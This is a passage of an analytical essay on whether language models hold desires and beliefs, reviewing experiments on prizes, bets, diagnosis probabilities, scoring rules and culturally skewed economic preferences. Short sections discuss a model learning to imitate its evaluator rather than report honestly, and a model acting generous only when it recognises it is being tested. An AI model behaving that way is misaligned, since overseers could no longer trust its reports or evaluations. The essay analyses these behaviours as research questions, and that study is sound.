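Someone who thinks the models have desires could object that they didn't believe in the prize, which is a reasonable doubt because no sponsor existed. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* answers that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief in the prize much more often than suspicion. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because a mention of biological weapons might disturb a model's writing whether or not it believes anyone will build them.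 The giraffe bets are a better reply, because most models recognised the note about the bet as an attempt to manipulate them, yet their estimates still changed.

Perhaps the models already gave each request all the effort it seemed to call for, and the plea changed the request. This explanation is harder to dismiss. It implies that the models put the user's request first, so the prize makes no difference. It fits the writing competitions well, but it doesn't explain why models skewed estimates that the user wanted to be accurate, unless they thought the user secretly preferred the good cause. Qwen3.6 said something like this in its reasoning about the giraffes.

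The artefact reading predicts the null result most directly. It explains less easily why ratings from one conversation predicted choices between leisure activities in another, even though the user had asked for random picks.

### How far can an interpreter narrow the claim?

An interpretationist would count the null result as a failed prediction. If the model wants pandas to be saved, it should write a better essay when saving pandas is the reward, but its essays were no better. The interpretationist can withdraw the claim that the model wants pandas to be saved, or narrow it.

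If the model wants pandas to be saved only when it is choosing between two listed outcomes, the word "wants" adds nothing to "chooses". The claim still has some content, because the fitted utilities predict the model's choices between new pairs. But a desire helps explain behavior by combining with many different beliefs to predict many different actions. Lederman and Mahowald require an attribution to cover a wide range of circumstances, which rules out a desire that appears on only one kind of questionnaire.

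A more interesting version is that models act on their rankings when the content of an answer determines who benefits, but don't adjust the quality of their work to get outcomes they rank higher. This would explain the results on donation advice, bets and supposedly random picks, and why better prizes didn't produce better essays. It fits the variation in failed payments less well, unless that variation comes from wariness about certain recipients. If an interpreter adds an exception for each result that doesn't fit, the hypothesis will become a list of experiments that explains as little as the lectern's "desire" to stay put.

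The narrower claim can still be tested with new predictions. If it is right, the seven models that wrote no better when the reward was saving pandas should shift their giraffe estimates to save pandas, and do so more often as the gap in fitted utility grows. They should also favour the entry with the panda prize when they judge someone else's essay competition. If neither happens, the fitted utilities describe how these models answer questions about outcomes, and there is no reason to call those utilities desires.

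## Probabilities and decisions in medical diagnosis: testing reported beliefs

Beliefs are easier to study than preferences in one respect, because an experimenter can compare them with the facts. If a model puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 30 per cent, the experimenter can check that estimate against the records of similar patients. But an accurate estimate need not be a belief, because a model might produce a sensible number when asked for a probability and then choose a diagnosis on some other basis.

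### Paying people for honest probabilities

Besides bets, economists use scoring rules, which set a payment based on the reported probability and the outcome. A rule is proper if an honest report earns the most on average, as it did for the rain forecaster, who received one dollar minus the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report r and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain).

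A small change can ruin such a rule. Suppose the forecaster loses the plain difference between report and outcome instead of its square. If the forecaster's real probability is p, the average loss is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r.

When p is 0.3, this equals 0.3 + 0.4r, so the best report is r = 0. The same is true whenever p is below 0.5, so anyone who thinks rain is less likely than not does best to report that it is impossible.

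Even a proper rule works only if we know what the forecaster wants. Suppose a forecaster values a payment at its square root, a common way to represent a dislike of risk, and thinks rain is 80 per cent likely. A report of 80 per cent pays 96 cents if it rains and 36 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 74 per cent pays 93 cents or 45 cents. The lower report earns slightly less on average, but its average square root is higher (0.907 against 0.904), so this forecaster will understate the chance of rain. An economist who sees a report of 74 per cent can't tell whether it comes from this forecaster or from someone who believes 74 per cent and doesn't mind risk.

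Economists can at least assume that people prefer more money to less, and they can measure how much a person dislikes risk. They have no such starting point with a language model, which may not value the payment at all.

### Tests that work for any utility

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, therefore looked for tests that don't require knowing the model's preferences. They gave a model a short description of a patient, such as a man aged 50 to 69 in hospital with an abnormal heart tracing, and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same description and asked whether it could make a diagnosis, and what it would decide if it had to. They recorded the answer as yes, no or defer. They separated the questions because asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next.

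Both tests start from a random utility model. If the chooser believes that the patient is ill with probability p, the value of action a is

p · u(a, ill) + (1 − p) · u(a, healthy) + ε_a,

where u is the chooser's utility and ε_a is noise that has nothing to do with the patient. The description of the patient affects this value only through p. Now take all the patients for whom the chooser has the same p. Any differences in how it treats them come from noise, and the noise has no connection with who is really ill. So the chooser must pick each action equally often for the ill and the healthy:

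P(a | p, ill) = P(a | p, healthy).

Once we know the belief, the action carries no further information about the true state, whatever the chooser's utility. A chooser who dreads missing a disease will diagnose more of these patients than one who dreads false alarms, but neither can tell which of them are ill. The same is true of someone who exaggerates small probabilities, as many people do, because the exaggerated number still depends only on p.

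A model fails this test if its choices use information missing from its reported probabilities. Suppose it reports a 30 per cent chance of disease for each of 200 patients, of whom 60 are ill. The reports look accurate, since 30 per cent of the patients are ill. But 100 of the patients have a heart murmur, and 50 of those are ill, against 10 of the 100 without one. If the model diagnoses everyone with a murmur and nobody else, it diagnoses 50 of the 60 ill patients (83 per cent) and 50 of the 140 healthy ones (36 per cent). Someone who believed all 200 patients were equally likely to be ill could not do that, whatever their preferences.

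The other test concerns how choices change as the reported belief rises. The advantage of saying yes over saying no is

p · [u(yes, ill) − u(no, ill)] + (1 − p) · [u(yes, healthy) − u(no, healthy)].

Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 1, a false alarm −1, a missed case −3, and leaving a healthy patient alone 0. The advantage of saying yes is then 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 20 per cent. With other utilities the advantage is still a straight line in p, so it can't rise and then fall. A near-rational chooser who says yes more often at 40 per cent than at 20 per cent must therefore not say yes less often at 60 per cent than at 40 per cent. When deferring is also possible, the argument needs the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which language models often violated in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio questions.

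### Results in four clinical settings

The patient descriptions came from hospital records for structural heart disease and from a US telephone survey for diabetes and prediabetes. The others came from two statistical models supplied by a pediatric specialist, one for colic in crying infants and one for fever. In each of these four settings, Yamin and colleagues used 200 descriptions and repeated every question five times. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning.

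To measure how badly a model failed the first test, the researchers trained a program to predict the model's choices from the probabilities it reported. They then added whether each patient was actually ill to the program's inputs and measured how much the predictions improved. If the reported probabilities contained all the information the model used to choose, the predictions would not improve.

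| Setting | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Diabetes or prediabetes | 0.2% | 2.8% | −2.4% | 12.3% |
| Colic | 11.5% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fever | 4.7% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |

The three values between 0 and 1 per cent could be chance. GPT-5 did better in every setting when it reasoned at length, perhaps because its reports and its choices then came from similar calculations. But a low figure is less impressive for a weak model, because if its choices are unrelated to who is ill, they can't reveal any knowledge that its reports left out.

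On the other test, every model except Llama on diabetes became more likely to say yes rather than no as its reported probability rose. In half of the comparisons between Llama's higher and lower reports on diabetes, it was significantly less likely to say yes rather than no at the higher report. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations of any kind. The other models had violations that involved deferring in up to a third of comparisons, which may reflect the effect of a third option more than the models' beliefs.

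Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models' reports and choices are not fully consistent with rational decisions, but that the deviation is mild for many models and tasks. They also calculated a more formal measure of the link between choices and the truth, which was above zero in all 16 cases. Its size is hard to interpret, because it was highest for Llama on colic, where learning the truth hardly improved the predictions.

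A model can fail the test without holding anything back if its reports are noisy. Suppose it believes that some patients have a 20 per cent chance of being ill and others a 40 per cent chance, but it sometimes reports 30 per cent for both. Among the patients for whom it reports 30 per cent, it will diagnose more of those for whom it believes 40 per cent, and more of those will be ill, so it fails the test. When GPT-5 with minimal reasoning judged the same crying infant repeatedly, its answers had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 10 points when it reasoned at length.

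A model might also treat some patients differently for reasons other than their chance of being ill. If it diagnosed older patients more readily, and they were more often ill, its choices would carry extra information about who was ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a program that also had the patient's description. The improvements were usually smaller but remained significant in 12 of the 16 cases, which they interpret as inconsistency that the description doesn't explain. That interpretation can't be right if the program had the whole description and used it well, because the model never sees the diagnosis, so anything in its choice that is connected with the diagnosis must come from the description. The program had only 200 descriptions to learn from, so the remaining improvement more likely shows that it had not fully learned how the choices depended on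 them.

The researchers also told the models how they would score the reports. If the penalty is the squared difference, a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, but if it is the plain difference, the best answer is always 0 or 1. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports changed about as little under either rule as they did when the standard question was repeated. Yamin and colleagues take this as a sign of stable beliefs. It also suggests that the models did not respond to the incentive, which is a good reason not to rely on scoring rules to make them honest. Llama's reports changed by about 22 percentage points under both rules, although only the plain difference rewards a change.

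### Probabilities that contradict one another

A model's reported probabilities should also be consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40 per cent chance of heart disease. In answer to narrower questions, it gives a 30 per cent chance that the patient's heart tracing is abnormal. It also gives a 70 per cent chance of disease if the tracing is abnormal and a 20 per cent chance if it is normal. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of disease should be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 35 per cent, which is 5 points below the model's direct estimate.

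The gaps that Yamin and colleagues found were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and a model whose reports matched its choices did not necessarily give reports that were consistent with one another. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that coherence with the same law still varied about 4.5-fold across seven more recent frontier models. Coherence was unrelated to the length of a model's reasoning, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the model's answer was wrong.

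People also give probabilities that don't add up as they should. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models make similar errors. When a model judges the same event repeatedly, its answers vary most for events of middling probability, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths compare this pattern with the Bayesian sampler, a theory of human judgement in which a person estimates a probability by imagining a few cases, counting those in which the event happens, and adjusting the result towards one half.

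This process can produce incoherent answers from coherent probabilities. Suppose someone imagines five children and then adds one imaginary child with the condition and one without. If 40 per cent of children have a fever, the average answer is (2 + 1)/7, or 43 per cent. If half of the feverish children also have a rash, the average answer is (1 + 1)/7, or 29 per cent, for both "fever with a rash" and "fever without a rash". Together these add up to 57 per cent, 14 points more than the answer for fever. The number of imagined children with the condition varies most when its probability is near one half, which explains the pattern in repeated answers. So incoherent reports alone don't show that there is no coherent belief behind them.

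### Bets that contradict a stated belief

Some studies have found much worse mismatches between beliefs and actions. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then told them the market's probability and had them bet. Someone who thinks an event is 60 per cent likely when the market's probability is 40 per cent should bet that it will happen. To maximise the average logarithm of their wealth, they should stake a third of their money.

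The models placed at most 79 per cent of their bets on the side that their stated beliefs favoured, and the GPT models often placed fewer than half there. Most models' bets were further from the best bet for their stated beliefs than not betting would have been. Most models bet correctly on simple events such as a fair coin toss, so they weren't simply unable to calculate. Their bets were also fairly consistent with each other. When Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise average wealth instead of the average logarithm of wealth, 85 to 90 per cent of the bets stayed on the same side.

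The market's probability may be part of the explanation. The models didn't have it when they stated their beliefs, and the betting prompt stressed that the market was fair. A forecaster who estimates a probability of 60 per cent and then learns that a fair market puts it at 40 per cent has good reason to reconsider. The models may therefore have held a different belief when they bet, although the prompt also told them to bet according to their own beliefs.

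Pal and colleagues also tested whether models revise their beliefs correctly. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes, then supplied the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The model's second answer typically differed from the calculated probability by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the new measurements made the predictions worse.

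These "probabilities" came from the models' scores for the letters T and F, since the models often refused to state a number. This is a doubtful measure of belief. A doctor who thinks diabetes is 70 per cent likely and has to answer true or false will say "true" every time, so a model with the same belief could give the letter T a probability of 99 per cent. The choice of measure also affected another of the study's experiments, in which a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A sensible model should change its answer more readily when it is less confident. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B mostly did so when confidence was measured from repeated answers (a score of 0.64 out of 1), but the result was nearly the reverse when confidence was measured from its output scores (−0.89).

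### One belief behind sixteen answers

Any single report may be a noisy measure of belief, so it makes sense to combine many. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 patients who might have kidney disease. Three questions asked for the chance of disease, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One asked whether to screen the patient, and the rest presented four sets of stakes in three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of disease, told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening, or offered a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. These three versions are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the average result.

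Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers about a patient. The odds of a positive decision rise with z according to

ln(odds of yes) = α + β · ln(z/(1 − z)),

where β is positive and each question has its own α and β. The reported probability varies around z itself. To test this, they inferred z for new patients from a model's three probability answers and predicted its 13 decisions, or did the reverse. They also applied the method to Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and to forecasts of social science experiments.

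For the most capable models, z predicted the answers well, correctly ranking a model's answers to a pair of cases between 80 and 95 per cent of the time. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. In the best models, a single reported probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers combined, so asking a model for a probability is a fairly good method. The formula also predicted decisions in a subject, or with a form of instruction, that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Weaker models were less predictable in all these respects.

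The diagnosis results suggest another way to interpret the bets that troubled Pal and colleagues. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent screening decision, but this gap mostly disappeared in the strongest models. Some of the weaker models' answers to each kind of question still rose with z, so these models may have a degree of belief but fail to convert it correctly into a number or a bet. Risk aversion could also explain their reluctance to bet.

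A medical risk calculator with an adjustable threshold would also pass these tests for kidney disease, as a sceptic could point out. An interpretationist might treat the calculator as a minimal case, like the thermostat. But the calculator can't play Werewolf, and using a formula fitted to patients and survey experiments to predict what a model will do in that game comes closer to covering the wide range of circumstances that Lederman and Mahowald require.

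Wilder had asked whether beliefs belong to the model or to a particular conversation. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which passage preceded the question. Evidence from a different passage still helped to predict a model's answers, but usually less well than evidence from the same one. For these two models, beliefs seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

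### Better beliefs, more human preferences

An earlier study, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025), also found that beliefs become more orderly as models improve, but preferences do not. It tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 16 questions that psychologists have used to reveal people's biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. The most advanced models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Llama model.

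Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. But on the six preference questions, larger and newer models more often gave the typical human answer, which breaks the rules of expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave that answer to four questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one.

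Some of these questions resemble Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, but with money instead of lives. Most people prefer a sure gain of $500 to a 50% chance of $1,000, but choose the gamble when the same final amounts are described as losses from a larger starting sum.

Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that human ratings push a model's preferences towards human ones, while more data and computing power help it find correct statistical answers. Since the questions are famous, a larger model may also remember more of what psychologists wrote about them. But two less familiar tasks gave similar results. Larger models made better forecasts from a series of past values, and their investments depended more on eye-catching features of a price chart, as human investors' choices do.

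The trend in preferences may not have lasted, because the leading reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested usually chose the gamble with the higher average payoff.

### What passing the tests would show

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a model represents its beliefs. The representation should be accurate where we would expect the model to be right, reasonably coherent, and uniform, meaning that it works the same way across different subjects. The model should also use it to decide what to do.

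The experiments test behavioural versions of these criteria. The test of the law of total probability concerns coherence, and the predictions from patients to Werewolf concern uniformity. Yamin and colleagues describe their work as a way to apply the criterion of use. Their tests don't require accuracy, because someone can act sensibly on a mistaken belief. But Herrmann and Levinstein are interested in an internal representation, and comparing answers can't show that one exists.

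Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model's choices give no information about the truth beyond what its reports give, and change with those reports in the right way, then an agent that holds exactly the reported beliefs could produce the same data. This experiment couldn't distinguish the model from such an agent, but it doesn't follow that the model is one. A model that picked both its reports and its choices at random would meet the first condition, because its choices would carry no extra information about the truth.

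Another limitation is that the tests depend only on the order of the reports. Suppose a model always reported half the probability it acted on, saying 10 per cent when it acted on 20. Its reports would still contain all the relevant information, and its choices would still move in the right direction, so it would pass both tests. An observer could explain its readiness to diagnose at "10 per cent" by a strong dislike of missing a disease, because the tests assume nothing about what the model wants. Smolin and Wilder partly address this by specifying the stakes, since a model that accepts a 20 per cent threshold should switch its decision at a report of 20 per cent. But they must assume that the model adopts the stakes it is given. The strongest models' decisions came close to the instructed thresholds, which would be a surprising coincidence if their reports were badly out of scale.

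### Honest reports and an impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. This might seem to rule out testing a model's reported beliefs.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict is right, the model could learn either to say whether code is correct or to say what the engineer would conclude. The two policies give the same answers in training but differ later, when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Their theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside the training examples, any training method that has no way to favour one fully capable model over another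 may produce a model that imitates the evaluator. They don't show that this is likely, but they also prove that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every fully capable model will imitate the evaluator.

This is a limit on training models to be honest, whereas Yamin and colleagues only test the reports of existing models. Their method could catch some imitators. If a model reported what an average doctor would say but used better information to choose diagnoses, its choices would contain more information about the patients than its reports. The method would miss a model whose choices also imitated the doctor's. It also requires the experimenter to know who is ill, so it can't expose an imitator when nobody can check the diagnosis, which is when the imitator's answers would be most misleading.

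## Training text and WEIRD populations: whose preferences are measured

If a model only repeats what an average doctor would say, its answers are evidence about doctors, not about any belief of its own. Similarly, a model that splits $100 equally may only be reproducing some group's preferences, and people in different places split money very differently.

### An unusual group of people

Most experiments on human choice have used an unusual group of people. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) called them WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 96 per cent of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12 per cent of the world's population. Experimental economists also relied mostly on Western students.

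This matters partly because people in different societies make different choices. In *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with a day or two's wages to divide. The first player offers about 44 per cent on average in industrial societies. Across the fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent, and refusals varied just as much.

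| Group | Average offer | Offers refused | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little sharing or exchange outside the family |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camp) | 27% | 8 of 29 | Hunters share meat, but often reluctantly and for fear of gossip |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for everyone to share |

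The highest offers came from the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in crews of a dozen or more. Differences in how much people gain by working together and how much they rely on markets accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies. In nearly every group, the average offer was higher than the one that would have earned the most, so fear of refusal doesn't explain the generosity. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues suggest that players compared the unfamiliar game to a familiar situation and acted as they would there. The Orma of Kenya, for example, named a game about contributing to a common fund after the village collections that pay for schools and roads.

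Americans are at one end of this range. In a later round of experiments in fifteen societies, American adults made the highest average offers in the dictator game, nearly double those of the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia. A researcher who uses American data to compare a language model with "humans" is therefore comparing it with an atypical group.

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which measured patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity in 80,000 people from 76 countries. On average, people in the United States, Canada and Australia were 0.73 standard deviations more patient than the world average. People in sub-Saharan Africa were slightly less patient than the world average but 0.34 standard deviations more willing to take risks. Differences between countries accounted for only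 7 to 13.5 per cent of the variation between individuals, depending on the preference. So if we found that a model resembles the average American, we would still know little about which Americans it resembles.

### Which humans does a model resemble?

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust, politics and family. They asked each question 1,000 times and compared the model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

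To test the pattern more formally, they correlated GPT's average answers with each nation's average answers across 262 variables, then compared this resemblance with the nation's cultural distance from the United States. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues adapted the distance measure from genetics. It is the share of the total variation in survey answers that lies between two populations instead of within them, so it is zero if the two populations answer alike. Across the 49 nations with data, GPT tended to resemble a nation less the farther that nation was from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so distance accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance.

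This correlation is less informative than it looks, because Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the distances from earlier rounds of the same survey. It largely means that nations whose people answer like Americans also answer like GPT. National income per person correlated even more strongly with resemblance to GPT, at 0.85, so it is hard to say which of the five WEIRD traits matters most.

GPT also differed from every human population on some of the survey's main dimensions. The populations most similar to it were Western, but even they were not always very similar. Opinions about religion or politics are also a poor substitute for economic choices, which researchers have since tested more directly.

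### Economic choices since 2025

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports that, in the ultimatum game, some models offered as little as possible, some played much as people do, and some gave away considerably more than half. A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute (2026) suggests that the humanlike behaviour may come from training data dominated by human text. Another summary of the study attributes the generous offers to the risk that the other player would refuse, so even an offer of more than half may not show kindness.

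Gu, in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, which offered between 30 and 47 per cent. Gu correctly describes these offers as squarely within the human range. But 13 of the 18 groups that Henrich, Boyd and colleagues list also made average offers between 30 and 47 per cent, so we can't infer from this result which society the chatbots learned from.

Models also differ too much for a single population to explain them all. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found that four of ten models were consistently more generous than human players, while others were less generous. Only five of the ten offered more when the other player could refuse.

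The developer's country doesn't explain these differences well either. Wang and colleagues compared two American and two Chinese models with people in a game where the player opens some of 100 boxes. Each box pays the same amount, but one hides a bomb that wipes out all the earnings. The American models, GPT and Llama, were more cautious than people, while the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, mostly opened 50 boxes. Opening 50 gives the highest average payoff, because a player who opens k boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − k)/100, which makes the average payoff proportional to k(100 − k). The Chinese models may therefore have been maximizing the average payoff rather than showing a national attitude to risk. In a game about contributing to a common fund, DeepSeek gave more than people did and Qwen gave less. Rankings of countries also had not followed the developer's nationality.

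Changing the language of the prompt has the advantage of keeping the model the same. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports an ultimatum game between models in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In one version of the prompt, the language made no significant difference to the first player's earnings but did affect the second player's, mainly because the results in Gujarati differed from those in English and Hindi. These results show no obvious cultural pattern.

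Translation can also change a prompt's instructions. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. The prompts described the payoffs as penalties, but the Arabic and Chinese versions told the players to maximise a reward. A model that cooperates less in Chinese might therefore be responding to a contradictory instruction rather than to anything it learned from Chinese writers. The researchers treat the five versions as different prompts, not as translations of one prompt.

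### The price of an hour

Another approach keeps the language fixed and changes only the user's nationality. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a user from one of 193 countries should accept a payment of between $1 and $25 for a one-hour delay to an appointment. For each country, they estimated the payment at which the model switched from refusing to accepting. They then measured how much of the variation between countries they could explain with average income, or with patience scores from studies of people.

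| Model | Africa | Europe | Variation explained by income | Variation explained by patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 | 26% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 | 82% | 30% |
| GLM 5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 | 84% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 | 39% | 16% |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 | 24% | 7% |

All five models, whether American, Chinese or French, set the highest average payment for Europeans. For DeepSeek and GLM, the payments followed income so closely that the models may have been estimating what the user could earn in an hour, which is how economists often value time. The comparison with patience is less useful, because someone can be willing to wait a year for a larger sum and still hate sitting in a waiting room for an hour.

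Some of these national differences depend on the wording. With one of the three wordings, Mistral set the payment at $25 for every country. Even the stable differences reflect a model's guesses about what an hour is worth to someone else, so they are not evidence of the model's own preference about time. To check these guesses, researchers need choices made by people in the same places. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for lotteries, with participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing.

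### How a skewed population can affect the results

The training corpus is the most obvious source of skew. Almost half of the world's population, about 3.6 billion people, had no internet access in 2023, according to a United Nations estimate that both Atari and colleagues and *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cite. Those people write very little of the web text that companies collect, and English is heavily over-represented in that text.

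The people who rate answers in post-training are a much smaller group. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, note that 40 contractors produced the data that OpenAI used for this stage of GPT-3.5's training. If raters like polite and even-handed answers, a model could learn to split money equally even if its training text is full of hard bargaining. To measure how much of a model's generosity comes from its raters, someone would have to train copies of the same model on ratings from different populations and then give each copy the same games.

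Indirect evidence suggests that the training text doesn't fully explain a model's preferences. American players tend to make generous offers and refuse low ones. GPT-4o shared equally but would accept $1 out of $100, which made it more like the Aché, who offered about half and refused nothing. Training to be a considerate assistant is a likelier source of this behavior than the Aché, from whom the model surely didn't learn it. We can therefore infer little about where a model's preference came from by finding the population it most resembles.

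Falk and colleagues chose their survey questions by testing which ones best predicted choices for real money in a German sample. They then checked that people in 22 countries understood the questions, and found that the answers correlated with behaviour such as saving and donating in almost every country. Anyone who gives the same questions to a language model is relying on a link between answers and behaviour that the researchers established only in people.

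A formula can also leave out motives that are rare in the populations its authors had in mind. Let w be the weight that the Fehr–Schmidt formula puts on having more than the other player. A second player who is offered a share s above one half then values it at

s − w(2s − 1).

Fehr and Schmidt's formula subtracts a penalty for getting more than the other player, and they assumed that the weight on this penalty is below 1. Accepting an offer above half is then always better than refusing it, so nobody should refuse one. But the Gnau and their neighbours the Au refused such offers about as often as low ones, apparently because a large gift would have put them in the giver's debt. A researcher who fits this formula to a language model's choices can't discover a motive like that, because the formula has no term for it.

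Finally, models are trained on text about the experiments themselves. Most of those experiments used Western students, so a model can learn those students' preferences from economics papers even if the rest of its training text is balanced. The training text may also include studies of other populations, so a model that convincingly imitates a Machiguenga villager could be recalling the published results.

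### Remembered experiments and recognised tests

Players in small-scale societies interpreted the games through familiar situations such as gifts, hunts and village collections. A language model asked to divide $100 has a much closer match to draw on, because the ultimatum game itself is in its training text. If the model has learned that people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, it can offer 45 per cent without any concern for fairness. Its offers would be consistent, change little with small changes in wording, and match the human data, so they could easily be mistaken for a preference.

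A model can also appear to prefer fairness because it recognises that its fairness is being tested and gives the kind of answer that was rated highly in training. Such a model would share generously even in a game that nobody had played before, but might not do so during ordinary work.

A researcher can detect memory by changing the game so that the familiar answer no longer fits. The prompt could keep the usual story of two prisoners but change the payoffs so that cooperating is better for each player whatever the other does. A model that still defects, and explains that defecting is the dominant choice, is repeating the textbook answer. The researcher can also keep the payoffs and remove the story. If the model's choices depend on the story and not the payoffs, memory is the better explanation. Disguising the game this way works best when it doesn't change who benefits. Cook and colleagues'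 currency trade did change this, because it replaced the other player with an institutional buyer.

Han and colleagues multiplied all the possible penalties in their basic game (0, 2, 6 and 10) by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes neither the order of the outcomes nor their relative sizes, so a player who cares only about the penalties should make the same choices. But cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt described them as selfish than if it described them as cooperative. For Claude and Gemini, this effect reversed at larger scales.

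People also take a large penalty more seriously than a small one, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction of no change holds only if a player cares about nothing but the stated penalties. But it is hard to see why low stakes would make a selfish player cooperate more than a cooperative player does. A model that gave the same answer to every prisoner's dilemma wouldn't show this reversal either. The result best fits the artefact reading, on which the numbers in the prompt produce the behaviour.

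A new game can show whether a model relies on memory, but not whether it recognises that it is being tested. To check for that, the researcher has to put the choice inside an ordinary task, or run the same choice with and without signs of evaluation. If the model is generous only when those signs are present, its generosity is a response to being tested.

### Changing what a model reads

Comparing models with populations can't show that training text causes a preference, because models differ in many other ways. The most direct test is to change the training text and see whether the model's choices change.

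In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained four separate copies of Qwen3-32B, each on a different collection of documents about how people use AI chatbots. Another model wrote the documents, which included news articles, research papers and forum threads. The four collections were based on the same 1,625 situations but gave most users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals, or just finishing a task.

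The copies played a trust game, in which the model has $10 and can send some of it to another player. The experimenter triples whatever the model sends, and the other player may return part of the tripled amount. When the model had no information about the other player, the copy trained on stories of exploitative users predicted it would get less money back and sent less than the copy trained on stories of helpful users. Both sent more than the original model, so some of the change came from the training itself and not from the motives in the documents.

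In other rounds, the researchers showed the model the other player's last ten exchanges. Sometimes a random device, not a person, decided how much to return.

| Record, and who decides what to return | Sent by the copy trained on helpful users | Sent by the copy trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, a person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Generous, a user of AI assistants | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Generous, a random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
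| Exploitative, a person | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Exploitative, a random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

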